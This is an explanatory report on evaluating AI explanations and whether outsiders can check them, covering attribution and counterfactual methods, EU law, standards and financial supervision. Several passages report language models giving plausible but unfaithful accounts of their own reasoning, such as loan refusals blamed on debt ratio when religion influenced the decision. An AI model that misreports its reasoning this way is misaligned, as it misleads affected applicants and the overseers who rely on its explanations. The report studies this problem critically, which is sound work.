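# Standardising the evaluation of AI explanations so that outsiders can check them

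## What an AI explanation is and what it means to evaluate one

An AI explanation is an account of how or why an AI system produced a particular output from a particular input. A customer may ask for one after a bank's software refuses a loan, or a doctor may ask for one before acting on a computer's diagnosis. The idea is about as old as AI systems themselves. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). But a modern model may consist of billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and nobody can find the reason for an output just by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies this problem, therefore rely heavily on post-hoc explanations, which a second program computes after training.

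Evaluating an explanation means finding out whether it is good, and for whom. The field has no agreed way of doing this, which matters more because the person receiving the explanation usually can't choose the test. The explanation provider, the party that produces the explanation and gives it to the recipient, is usually the company that built or runs the system, and that company usually chooses both the method and the standard for judging the result.

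### One refused loan, explained three ways

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical lender whose model considers income, gender and years worked. To add some made-up numbers, suppose the model gives one point per €1,000 of yearly income, five points per year worked and 20 points for being a man, and the lender approves any score of 70 or more. Alice earns €30,000 and has worked for four years. Her score is 30 + 20 + 0 = 50, so the lender turns her down.

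A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each input contributed to the output. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* defines an input's contribution as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The average is taken over a group of people called the reference dataset. Suppose that half of the applicants in it are men, that applicants earn €45,000 on average and the women among them €38,000, and that men and women have both worked for five years on average.

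| Input | Alice compared with all applicants | Alice compared with women only |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −15 | −8 |
| Years worked | −5 | −5 |
| Gender | −10 | 0 |
| Total (her score minus the group's average) | −30 | −13 |

Alice and the model are the same in both columns, and the arithmetic in both is correct. A lender that sent her only the right-hand column could report that gender contributed nothing. The same thing happens with real data in *Shapley Values*, where a model guesses the sex of penguins. Comparing one bird with its own species instead of with all penguins makes body weight the main reason for the guess.

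Most models that lenders would want explained are not simple sums of separate contributions from each input. The general method takes every possible subset of the other inputs, measures how much the output changes when the input in question is added, and averages the changes. It fills in missing inputs with values from randomly drawn members of the reference dataset. SHAP, a widely used tool, uses roughly this method. Another tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near the case being explained.

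A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the form, with the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. The form is attractive because nobody has to understand or disclose the inside of the model. Ideally the change is the smallest that works, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures. Alice reaches 70 with a €10,000 raise and two more years of work, with a €20,000 raise alone, with four more years of work alone, or by being a man. In Hinns and colleagues' story, the lender sends her the first of these, and she finds it reasonable. Wachter and colleagues knew that one decision can have many counterfactuals and thought several might serve a person better than one, but that requires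 the lender to show Alice more than one.

The third form needs a scorer that can produce text, such as a language model, instead of a formula. A lender that uses a language model to assess the application can also ask it for reasons. The reply is a self-explanation, which is the model's own account, in words, of why it gave its answer. For Alice, it might mention a modest income and a short work history. Much of the appeal of self-explanations is that anyone can read them.

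### Convincing and accurate are different properties

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stressed the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which later work has taken up. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output.

A small sum shows one without the other. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the company followed the activity inside its model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path computed roughly how large the sum was, another computed the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got there, the answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That answer is plausible and unfaithful. An account of the two parallel paths would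 be much closer to faithful, and most people would find it an odd way to add. ("Closer" is as far as one can go, since by Anthropic's own account the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation.)

The gap between the reasons a model gives and what influenced its decision matters more with loans. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model refused one version because of an "insurmountable" debt-to-income ratio, but approved the other because good credit outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a reason in either response. A single pair proves little, because a language model can answer differently on a second run. Over 2,500 applications, though, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage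 points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, but nobody could have detected it by reading one of those answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are also wary of evaluating explanations by whether they help people do a task. In their thought experiment, a tool highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents the model.

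Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for self-explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes it to the way developers train language models, which makes their explanations plausible by default. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it produced that answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) challenges this view. It reasons that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of related cases, with other language models as the observers. Self-explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in prediction. They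 also improved predictions more than explanations written by other, sometimes stronger, models that had given the same answer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model has no special access to its own decisions. But 5% to 15% of self-explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. This is probably the most worrying result for oversight, because a person with a single explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

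### The missing answer key

Researchers can easily test a model that recognises cats by using photographs people have labelled, but nobody can label the model's reasons in the same way. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the right explanation depends on the particular model and on how its decisions change when the input changes, so researchers cannot reuse one set of correct answers for other models, or even for the same model later in training.

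Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) go further in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, arguing that a complicated model's decision generally has no unique true reason, even for an expert who can inspect everything. Alice's table shows the same problem in a very simple model. Every weight is visible, but the question of how much gender counted against her still has two correct answers.

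Statements about a model can still be true or false. The lender would have approved Alice if she had been a man, and running the model once with each gender would confirm this, so the claim that gender plays no part in the model is false. The difficulty is in choosing among the true statements and, for opaque models, in describing an inner process that nobody has observed.

So researchers use proxies instead, which are properties they expect a good explanation to have. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) sort the existing quality metrics (formulas that score an explanation) into six families, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A common faithfulness test deletes the words that an explanation ranks as important and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out the assumptions behind such tests. One, which underlies deletion, is that the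 parts of an input contribute independently. Another, which underlies tests that require similar explanations for similar cases, is that the model reasoned similarly when it made similar decisions on similar inputs.

Both assumptions are harder to defend for language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that a model may still predict a text's sentiment after the tester has removed every word that expresses it. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different proxies may also capture different aspects of faithfulness, so that conclusions vary between tasks and models.

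When there is no answer key for checking an explanation, researchers can create one. For the benchmark *Pando* (2026), researchers trained language models to follow decision rules that they had chosen themselves, over inputs with ten named fields, so they knew which fields ought to matter. A rule or behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a test model is a planted ground truth. A method that finds planted rules may not also find the habits a model picks up unplanned.

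### Who explains to whom

The developer builds the model, and the user of the system (here the lender) applies it to people. Often one company does both. The affected person is Alice. An auditor is an outside party that checks claims about the model and does not answer to the provider, and a regulator enforces the rules. Developers use explanations to find bugs, while regulators and auditors, as Martens and colleagues note, may want formal documentation that would overwhelm an applicant.

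Wachter and colleagues name three aims of an explanation for the affected person: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change next time. An explanation can serve one of these aims while undermining another. The advice about a raise and two more years helps Alice with her next application, but it keeps her from learning the ground on which she could have contested this decision.

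That is why it matters whether provider and recipient want the same thing. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when the parties' interests align, as when a company building software to detect skin cancer works with the doctors who will use it. They call it adversarial when interests conflict, as between a bank and a refused applicant who suspects discrimination. The Dun & Bradstreet case at the EU's Court of Justice, in which a customer was refused a mobile phone contract because of a credit check, was adversarial. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are altogether unsuitable in adversarial settings.

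Parties can have opposed interests without acting in bad faith. A lender, for example, may reasonably fear that precise counterfactuals will reveal its approval thresholds or teach people to game them. The same lender can also use the same software both when its engineers debug the model and when its lawyers answer a complaint. Evidence that a method helps the engineers is little guide to how it works when someone has a reason to choose among its outputs.

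### What an outsider can see

How much an outsider can check depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual terms. Black-box access means choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. White-box access adds full access to the model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access means access to surrounding material, such as training data, source code and documentation.

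Alice has less access than any of these, since she has seen only one input and one output. With black-box access, an auditor could resubmit her application with only the gender changed and see the decision flip. With white-box access, the auditor could read the 20-point weight directly. Neither would reveal which reference dataset the lender used for its attribution, or how it picked one counterfactual from the list, because those choices are not in the model. They belong to what Hinns and colleagues call the explanation specification, which is everything that determines an explanation: the model, data, method, settings and rule for choosing among candidates. An auditor needs outside-the-box access to see it.

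Such access is scarce. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) finds that a company's internal teams typically have white-box access, that regulators and trusted third-party auditors get partial or sometimes full access, and that independent researchers and the public get black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced systems is still at the developer's discretion.

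### What a standard could fix

A standard could specify the explanation method, for example by requiring Shapley values with all applicants as the reference dataset. Gender's contribution in Alice's case would then be −10, whatever the lender preferred. Outsiders could hold lenders to this rule even though, as Bordt and colleagues would object, no principle favours that method over its rivals.

Or it could leave the method open and require any explanation to reach a certain score on a fixed metric. Seth and Sankarapu argue for common metrics, with separate benchmarks for fields such as health care and finance. They also warn that existing metrics have settings that people can adjust until the result looks good.

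Another option is to fix the test cases. *Pando* gives every method the same ten queries and answers, then tests how well each predicts the model's decisions on inputs it has not seen. This compares methods fairly, but Alice cannot use it to check whether the lender honestly applied a high-scoring method to her case.

Finally, a standard could fix the procedure by requiring the provider to commit to its explanation specification beforehand and keep what an outsider needs to rerun it. Hinns and colleagues favour this approach, and one of their examples shows why the timing matters. A woman refused a loan has five possible counterfactuals. If the lender ranks them by the fewest changed inputs, the top one changes her gender. If it ranks them by a standard measure of distance, the top one keeps her gender the same and requires €1,000 more income, a permanent job and one more year of age. Both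 rankings are defensible, so a lender that sees the list before announcing its rule can pick the rule that gives the answer it prefers. A successful rerun shows that the stated specification yields the stated explanation, but not whether the lender tried other specifications first.

No matter which of these a standard fixes, the provider still controls something else, whether that is the data, the settings or the choice of what to send. How could an outsider check an explanation without trusting the provider?

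## What laws and published standards require of explanations

In 2022, an Austrian court referred a case about explaining automated decisions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, named in the court papers only as CK, because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how the firm had reached that result. The ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), settles a good deal about what a company has to explain, but much less about how anyone can check whether the explanation is true.

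CK's claim rests on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. When a computer alone takes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, the article lets that person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation responsible for using the personal data.

### The score that contradicted the refusal

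CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the information. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrets protected anything beyond what it had already sent her. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the score was produced. The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet added nothing to its explanation. Vienna's city administration, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so on the ground that the firm had done enough.

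CK then sued the city, and the Vienna Administrative Court saw clear signs that the explanation was contrary to the facts, a bigger problem than its vagueness. The information CK had, including the score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but in the actual profiling she had been judged unable to be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information Dun & Bradstreet still had to give CK. The expert's minimum list consisted of the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of the scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

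Alice's refused loan shows why the fifth item matters. Suppose her lender sent her a false formula that left out the 20 points for being a man. She would add 30 points for income to 20 for work, get 50, and conclude that the lender had told the truth. The false formula gives her the right score because the missing term is zero for every woman. She would find the missing 20 points only if she could also see the data and scores of some men.

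The Vienna court agreed with its expert that only this minimum would allow anyone to verify the information. It reasoned that without verification the right of access would be useless, since any controller could provide incorrect information. So it asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can tell whether it is accurate.

### What the judges decided, and what they passed over

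The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. Even when the system is complex, the controller must explain enough for the person to understand at least which of their data it used.

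The judges also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the controller to say how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. However, the judgment has no rule for choosing among counterfactuals and doesn't require more than one. Alice's lender could tell her about the raise and the two extra years of work and claim to have followed the Court's suggestion. Her best reply would be that she must also be able to understand which of her data the lender used, and that gender was among them, but she could argue this only if she already suspected it.

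The Court did not really answer the Vienna court's question about checking whether Dun & Bradstreet had described its calculation truthfully. It merged that question with two others and rephrased all three as whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation. It then observed that a different part of Article 15 gives people a right to check the accuracy of their *personal data*. That right would help CK if the firm had her date of birth wrong, but not if it had misdescribed its calculation.

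CK can obtain the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet produced for the phone operator, and the firm must explain how the actual profiling reached its result and why that result differed from the score it sent her. Because the explanation must describe the profiling "actually applied", a false explanation breaches the law, however clear it is. In this field's terms, the Court requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible. It names a way to make them intelligible but doesn't say how to test whether they are faithful.

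The case also concerned trade secrets. Austrian law had a general rule against access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule. A controller that considers part of the information secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides, case by case, how much the person may see. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court could use the confidential material to check independently that the explanation was accurate. The Court's answer deals only with balancing the parties' interests. An authority that has the formula can still use it to check the explanation, and Article 58 of the GDPR separately entitles it to all the information it needs for its work. The judgment therefore leaves room for an outsider with good access to check the explanation, but it doesn't require anyone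 to do so.

These rights may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act splits the duty between two companies

If a loan officer looks at the model's score and then refuses Alice, the lender may argue that a person made the decision and that the GDPR right in Article 15(1)(h) does not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such cases, because it applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes credit assessment and recruitment.

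Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Of the high-risk categories listed in the Act, the article exempts only critical infrastructure. It also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

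Under Article 86, the deployer owes this explanation. The Act defines the deployer as whoever uses a system under its own authority, and the "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name (definitions reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The explanation provider here is therefore the deployer, not the Act's "provider". A small lender that bought its scoring software would have to explain decisions by a model it did not build and may never have been able to inspect.

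Article 13 should make this possible by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must describe, where applicable, its technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13 thus requires the developer to inform the lender, and Article 86 requires the lender to inform Alice. Neither article specifies a method of explanation or a test of whether the explanation Alice receives is true. If the software's explanation tool misleads the lender, the lender can pass the error on to her in good faith.

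BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, wants official guidelines to fill in some of the detail. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling should also guide the interpretation of Article 86, since both laws use the word "meaningful". It asks that consumers receive explanations without having to request them, and that a deployer who thinks it doesn't owe an explanation give its reasons within a short deadline. It also proposes that consumers first obtain the explanation and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85.

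The two-step route would at least bring in an outsider with legal powers. But the consumer's complaint depends on what the explanation discloses, such as the use of biased data. If the explanation leaves out gender, the consumer has nothing to complain about. BEUC wants explanations to be good enough to reveal infringements, but it doesn't propose a way to check whether they are.

### In force, with almost nothing to apply to

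*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Developers therefore do not yet have to meet Article 13.

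The start date of Article 86 is less obvious, but on the text of the Act it has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows. Provisions that the Act does not list as exceptions follow its general starting date, which is still 2 August 2026 in the amended text that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. Steptoe's law firm commentary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, is consistent with this reading. It notes that the Omnibus does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address.

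Alice may still be unable to use Article 86. Article 111(2), which was also amended, covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III requirements start. The Act applies to the operators of those systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Taken literally, this exempts every private lender's current system, because any system now in use predates December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The rules defining which systems are high-risk are also postponed, which makes it even harder to rely on Article 86 today.

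So Article 86 seems to be in force with almost nothing to apply to. A court might disagree, because lawmakers left it off the list of postponed provisions and it would be odd to enact a right that nobody can exercise. But an applicant refused in December 2026 would be much better off relying on the GDPR.

### The regulator with access to the model

The Act treats general-purpose models differently. These models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and their developers answer to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office has had enforcement powers under three articles since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documentation and information from the developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. To do so, it can request access through a programming interface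 or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts (the EU's voluntary code of practice separately covers external evaluators whom developers bring in). Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market.

These powers come much closer than Article 86 to what an auditor would want, because the Office can run a model itself instead of relying on the developer's description. But the powers are meant for establishing whether a developer complies with the Act and whether its model is dangerous. A developer's explanation of its model's behaviour might come up in such an investigation, but the three articles contain no guidance on how the Office should grade it. A person in Alice's position also cannot start an evaluation.

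According to the Omnibus's recitals, the Office now has sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, except in some cases where sectoral supervisors remain in charge. It can inspect premises and impose fines. A bank that builds a loan assistant on another company's language model stays under national supervision, so the national authority would hear about a bad explanation, but only the Office could examine the underlying model.

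The amended Article 77 also gives national bodies that enforce equality law a clearer way to get evidence. They can obtain documentation that exists under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the developer or deployer where necessary. This may be more useful than the explanation to someone who suspects that gender played a part in a refusal.

### An explanation that need not be the reason

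Laws like these typically leave technical detail to standards. The most directly relevant one is TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability that the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. It covers an AI system's life from first idea to retirement and has a clause of about two pages on evaluating a system's "explainability component". It offers guidance on which approaches suit which aims, but does not set a test that products pass or fail.

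ISO/IEC defines an explanation as the expression of either a rationale or a justification in a form that people can understand. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing the decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected the system, so it does not have to be what drove the output.

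In Arcuschin and colleagues' pair of loan applications, which differed only in religion, Claude attributed the one refusal to the debt ratio. A poor debt ratio is a sufficient ground for refusing a loan, so it would seem to qualify as a justification, and therefore as an explanation, even if religion had made the difference.

ISO/IEC made this choice openly, reasoning that several paths may lead from an input to an output and that an applicant gains most from hearing about the ones they can control. An explanation for an applicant can therefore put comprehension ahead of "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system", which is sensible for somebody planning their next application. But the same document lists "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" among the purposes of explainability, and a justification cannot serve that purpose. A lender that followed the specification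 and sent a well-written justification could also fall short of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling by failing to explain the procedure "actually applied".

The specification contains a partial test, "behavioural accuracy", which it defines as the match between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the decisions that the system makes. The debt-ratio explanation would do badly on this test. It leads to a refusal for the second applicant, who had the same ratio, but the model approved that applicant. Behavioural accuracy is close to counterfactual simulatability, and an outsider with black-box access could measure it. However, the definition does not specify which cases to try, how many to try, or what score is good enough, and a regulator would need all of these to enforce it.

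The draft specification that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 has an annex on concerns and limitations. One part covers "excessive persuasion", including how persuasive explanations interact with readers' expertise. Another covers human biases, such as confirmation bias and over-interpretation. The annex is "informative", meaning in standards language that it contains no requirements, so a company can follow the specification without doing anything about persuasion.

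The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been more explicit about faithfulness in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under its principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should understand those explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The third principle, "explanation accuracy", means faithfulness, and NIST distinguishes it from whether the decision was right. The debt-ratio explanation would fail under these principles. However, the principles are voluntary, and NIST set no required measurement or minimum score.

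### The European standards that are still missing

European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request to supply the technical detail for the AI Act. A developer that follows one is presumed to conform. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because the authorities then have to show that the product breaks the law. If a harmonised standard included a test of explanations, that test would immediately become the most important one in Europe.

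The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. None of them covers the explanation that a deployer owes to an affected person under Article 86, so there will probably be no harmonised standard for it. The closest area is "transparency and information provisions for users", which corresponds to Article 13. The area headed "accuracy" concerns how well the system does its job, and an accurate system can still come with a misleading explanation.

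Even the standards already requested are late. The European Parliament and Council cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Danish Standards' status report of 10 July, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), listed drafts on taxonomy, cybersecurity, risk management and logging as out for public consultation, the last of these until 20 August. Drafts on bias and data quality were due to go out in September. Only the standard on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work, had passed its formal vote, and publication was expected over the summer. The Commission must still review each finished standard before the presumption of conformity applies. On that timetable, Europe entered the autumn of 2026 without a complete or nearly complete standard on the quality of an explanation.

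### What supervisors ask of banks

Outsiders have scrutinised the models of banks and insurers for much longer. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews how financial supervisors deal with explainability. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own. It covers guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability by name. The rest imply it by requiring that a bank's board understands its models well enough, that the documentation sets out their logic and limits, and that people who did not build a model validate it.

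That last requirement comes closest, of any in these rules, to a routine check by someone other than the explanation's author. However, the validators usually work for the bank, and they check the model as a whole. The check is weaker when a bank buys its model from another company. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The American and Japanese guidelines let banks adapt their validation to the information they can get, while the Emirati central bank considers a model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

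Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain why nobody has set a threshold. Citing Bordt and colleagues, they list the lack of universally accepted metrics for an explanation's correctness or completeness among the limitations of current techniques. An example they take from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors shows the kind of explanation that can pass as a result. An insurer might tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The figures sound exact, but the customer doesn't know which comparison group the insurer used. In Alice's case, the choice of comparison group was enough to change gender's share of the total from a third to zero.

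The paper itself recommends that supervisors make firms set explainability standards according to how risky each use is, and then allow some exceptions. A bank could use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent repeatability tests, possibly by third parties, and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme situations. This is a reasonable way to manage the risk that a model behaves erratically, but it does less for a refused applicant, because a model that consistently marks women down would pass a repeatability test. The case for exceptions also assumes that opaque models perform better, and the paper notes a Canadian report that questions whether they always do.

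The 2023 draft of Canada's guideline on model risk called for validators to make sure that the people concerned can understand a model, which is more explicit than most. In July 2026, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported that the country's banks and insurers had less than a year left to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, already examines explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it did so in greater depth where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors or FINMA itself, and that it looked at how the application behaves under different conditions. Such a test does not rely on the firm's word, as long as the supervisor chooses the conditions.

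### Who may check, and against what

Legal texts establish who owes an explanation and which body can demand the documents behind it. They don't show how many people ask for an explanation, what they receive, or how often it is true. CK won a final court decision in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. Anyone who had read only the GDPR and the 2019 decision would have assumed that she had received her explanation. This is a single dispute, and disputes that reach the EU's highest court are unlikely to be typical.

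| Rule | Who explains, and to whom | Who may check | Test or threshold for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the affected person | Data protection authority or court, including material the controller considers secret | None; it must be intelligible and describe what the controller "actually applied" |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Developer to deployer | Market surveillance authority | None |
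| AI Act, Article 86 (from August 2026 on the text, with little to apply to before December 2027) | Deployer to the affected person | Market surveillance authority, for example after a complaint | None; it must be "clear and meaningful" |
| AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 (from August 2026) | Developer of a general-purpose model to the AI Office | AI Office and experts it appoints, with access to the model | None; the Office evaluates the model |
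| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Any organisation that adopts it, to its chosen audience | Nobody by right | Guidance on evaluation and a definition of behavioural accuracy, without a pass mark |
| NIST's four principles | Any organisation that adopts them, to its chosen audience | Nobody by right | Accuracy as a principle, without a required measure |
| European harmonised standards (in preparation) | Developer, mainly to deployers and authorities | Market surveillance authority, which must disprove conformity | None among the ten areas requested |
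| Financial supervisors' guidelines on model risk | Bank or insurer to its supervisor | Independent validators, internal audit and the supervisor | No accepted metric |

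## Experiments and proofs on how explanations can mislead

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies which of several true explanations a lender must send. This choice matters because different methods often produce different explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared ten counterfactual programs on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One program found no explanation. The other nine explanations ranged from changing one of the 14 facts on file to changing all of them.

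A program called SEDC changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, while another, DiCE, changed only the entry for other investments. A third, WIT, changed all 14 entries and was the only program to change the applicant's sex. Because WIT changed everything else too, its explanation doesn't show that sex mattered to the model. But a lender that preferred not to mention sex could have given any of the eight other explanations, all of which were true.

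Feature attributions can disagree even about the direction of an effect. In *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a 30-year-old patient a 23.5% probability of diabetes. According to SHAP, the patient's age raised that figure, but according to the paper's new method, age lowered it. Both results can be right because the methods measure different things. SHAP measures how much the output changes, on average, when an input moves from its average to the patient's value. The new method measures how much someone guessing the model's output should revise the guess on learning the patient's age. A patient who receives only one of these explanations has no way of knowing that the other exists.

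Even the same method can give different explanations under different settings, as Goethals and colleagues point out, and some programs give different explanations on two identical runs because they use random numbers. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity already lets a provider with something to hide offer explanations that nobody can contest, without a trick aimed at any particular method.

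Much of this choosing is probably innocent. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers settled disagreements between methods by arbitrary rules such as personal preference. They also list what a provider could gain by choosing less innocently, such as avoiding liability, promoting its own beliefs or making more money. These scenarios are hypothetical and don't show how often providers do this.

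### What counts as cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues found that researchers often worried about cherry-picked counterfactuals without defining them. In their own definition, a rule ranks every counterfactual that the provider's models and methods produce for a given person, for example by how few inputs each one changes. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not at the top of that ranking.

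Under a literal reading of the definition, a lender whose real rule was "never mention gender" would never cherry-pick, because it would always send its top-ranked explanation. Hinns and colleagues close this loophole by assuming that the rule is sound and that the provider set it without regard to the results. They leave each field to decide which rules are sound.

The earlier example of a refused woman with five possible counterfactuals is theirs, and the full figures show what an auditor could make of it. She is 30 and has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Any of these five profiles would have got her the loan:

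| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | Man | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | Woman | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Woman | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | Man | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | Man | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The last column gives the distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changes in income and age count as fractions of the range that each input covers in this example, which is €10,000 for income and five years for age. A change of gender or job counts as 1. The distance is √(0.3² + 1²), or 1.044, for e1 and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²), or 1.025, for e3.

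Suppose the lender sends her e3, and an auditor then asks how it chose. If the lender claims to prefer the fewest changes, the auditor can see that e1 has fewer, so the lender broke its own rule. If the lender claims to prefer the smallest scaled distance, it passes the check. Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for a provider withholding part of the real specification, or reporting it selectively, so that its choice appears to follow from what it has disclosed.

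Even an agreement to use scaled distance would leave the lender some freedom. If the lender changed only the range used to scale income, from €10,000 to €50,000, e1 would come first again, with a distance of 1.002 against 1.020 for e3.

An auditor who has this table can still see that three of the five candidates change the applicant's gender. That is reason enough to test the model for discrimination, the issue that matters most to the applicant. But the auditor can't show that the lender passed over e1 on purpose. The applicant has seen only e3, so she doesn't know about either problem.

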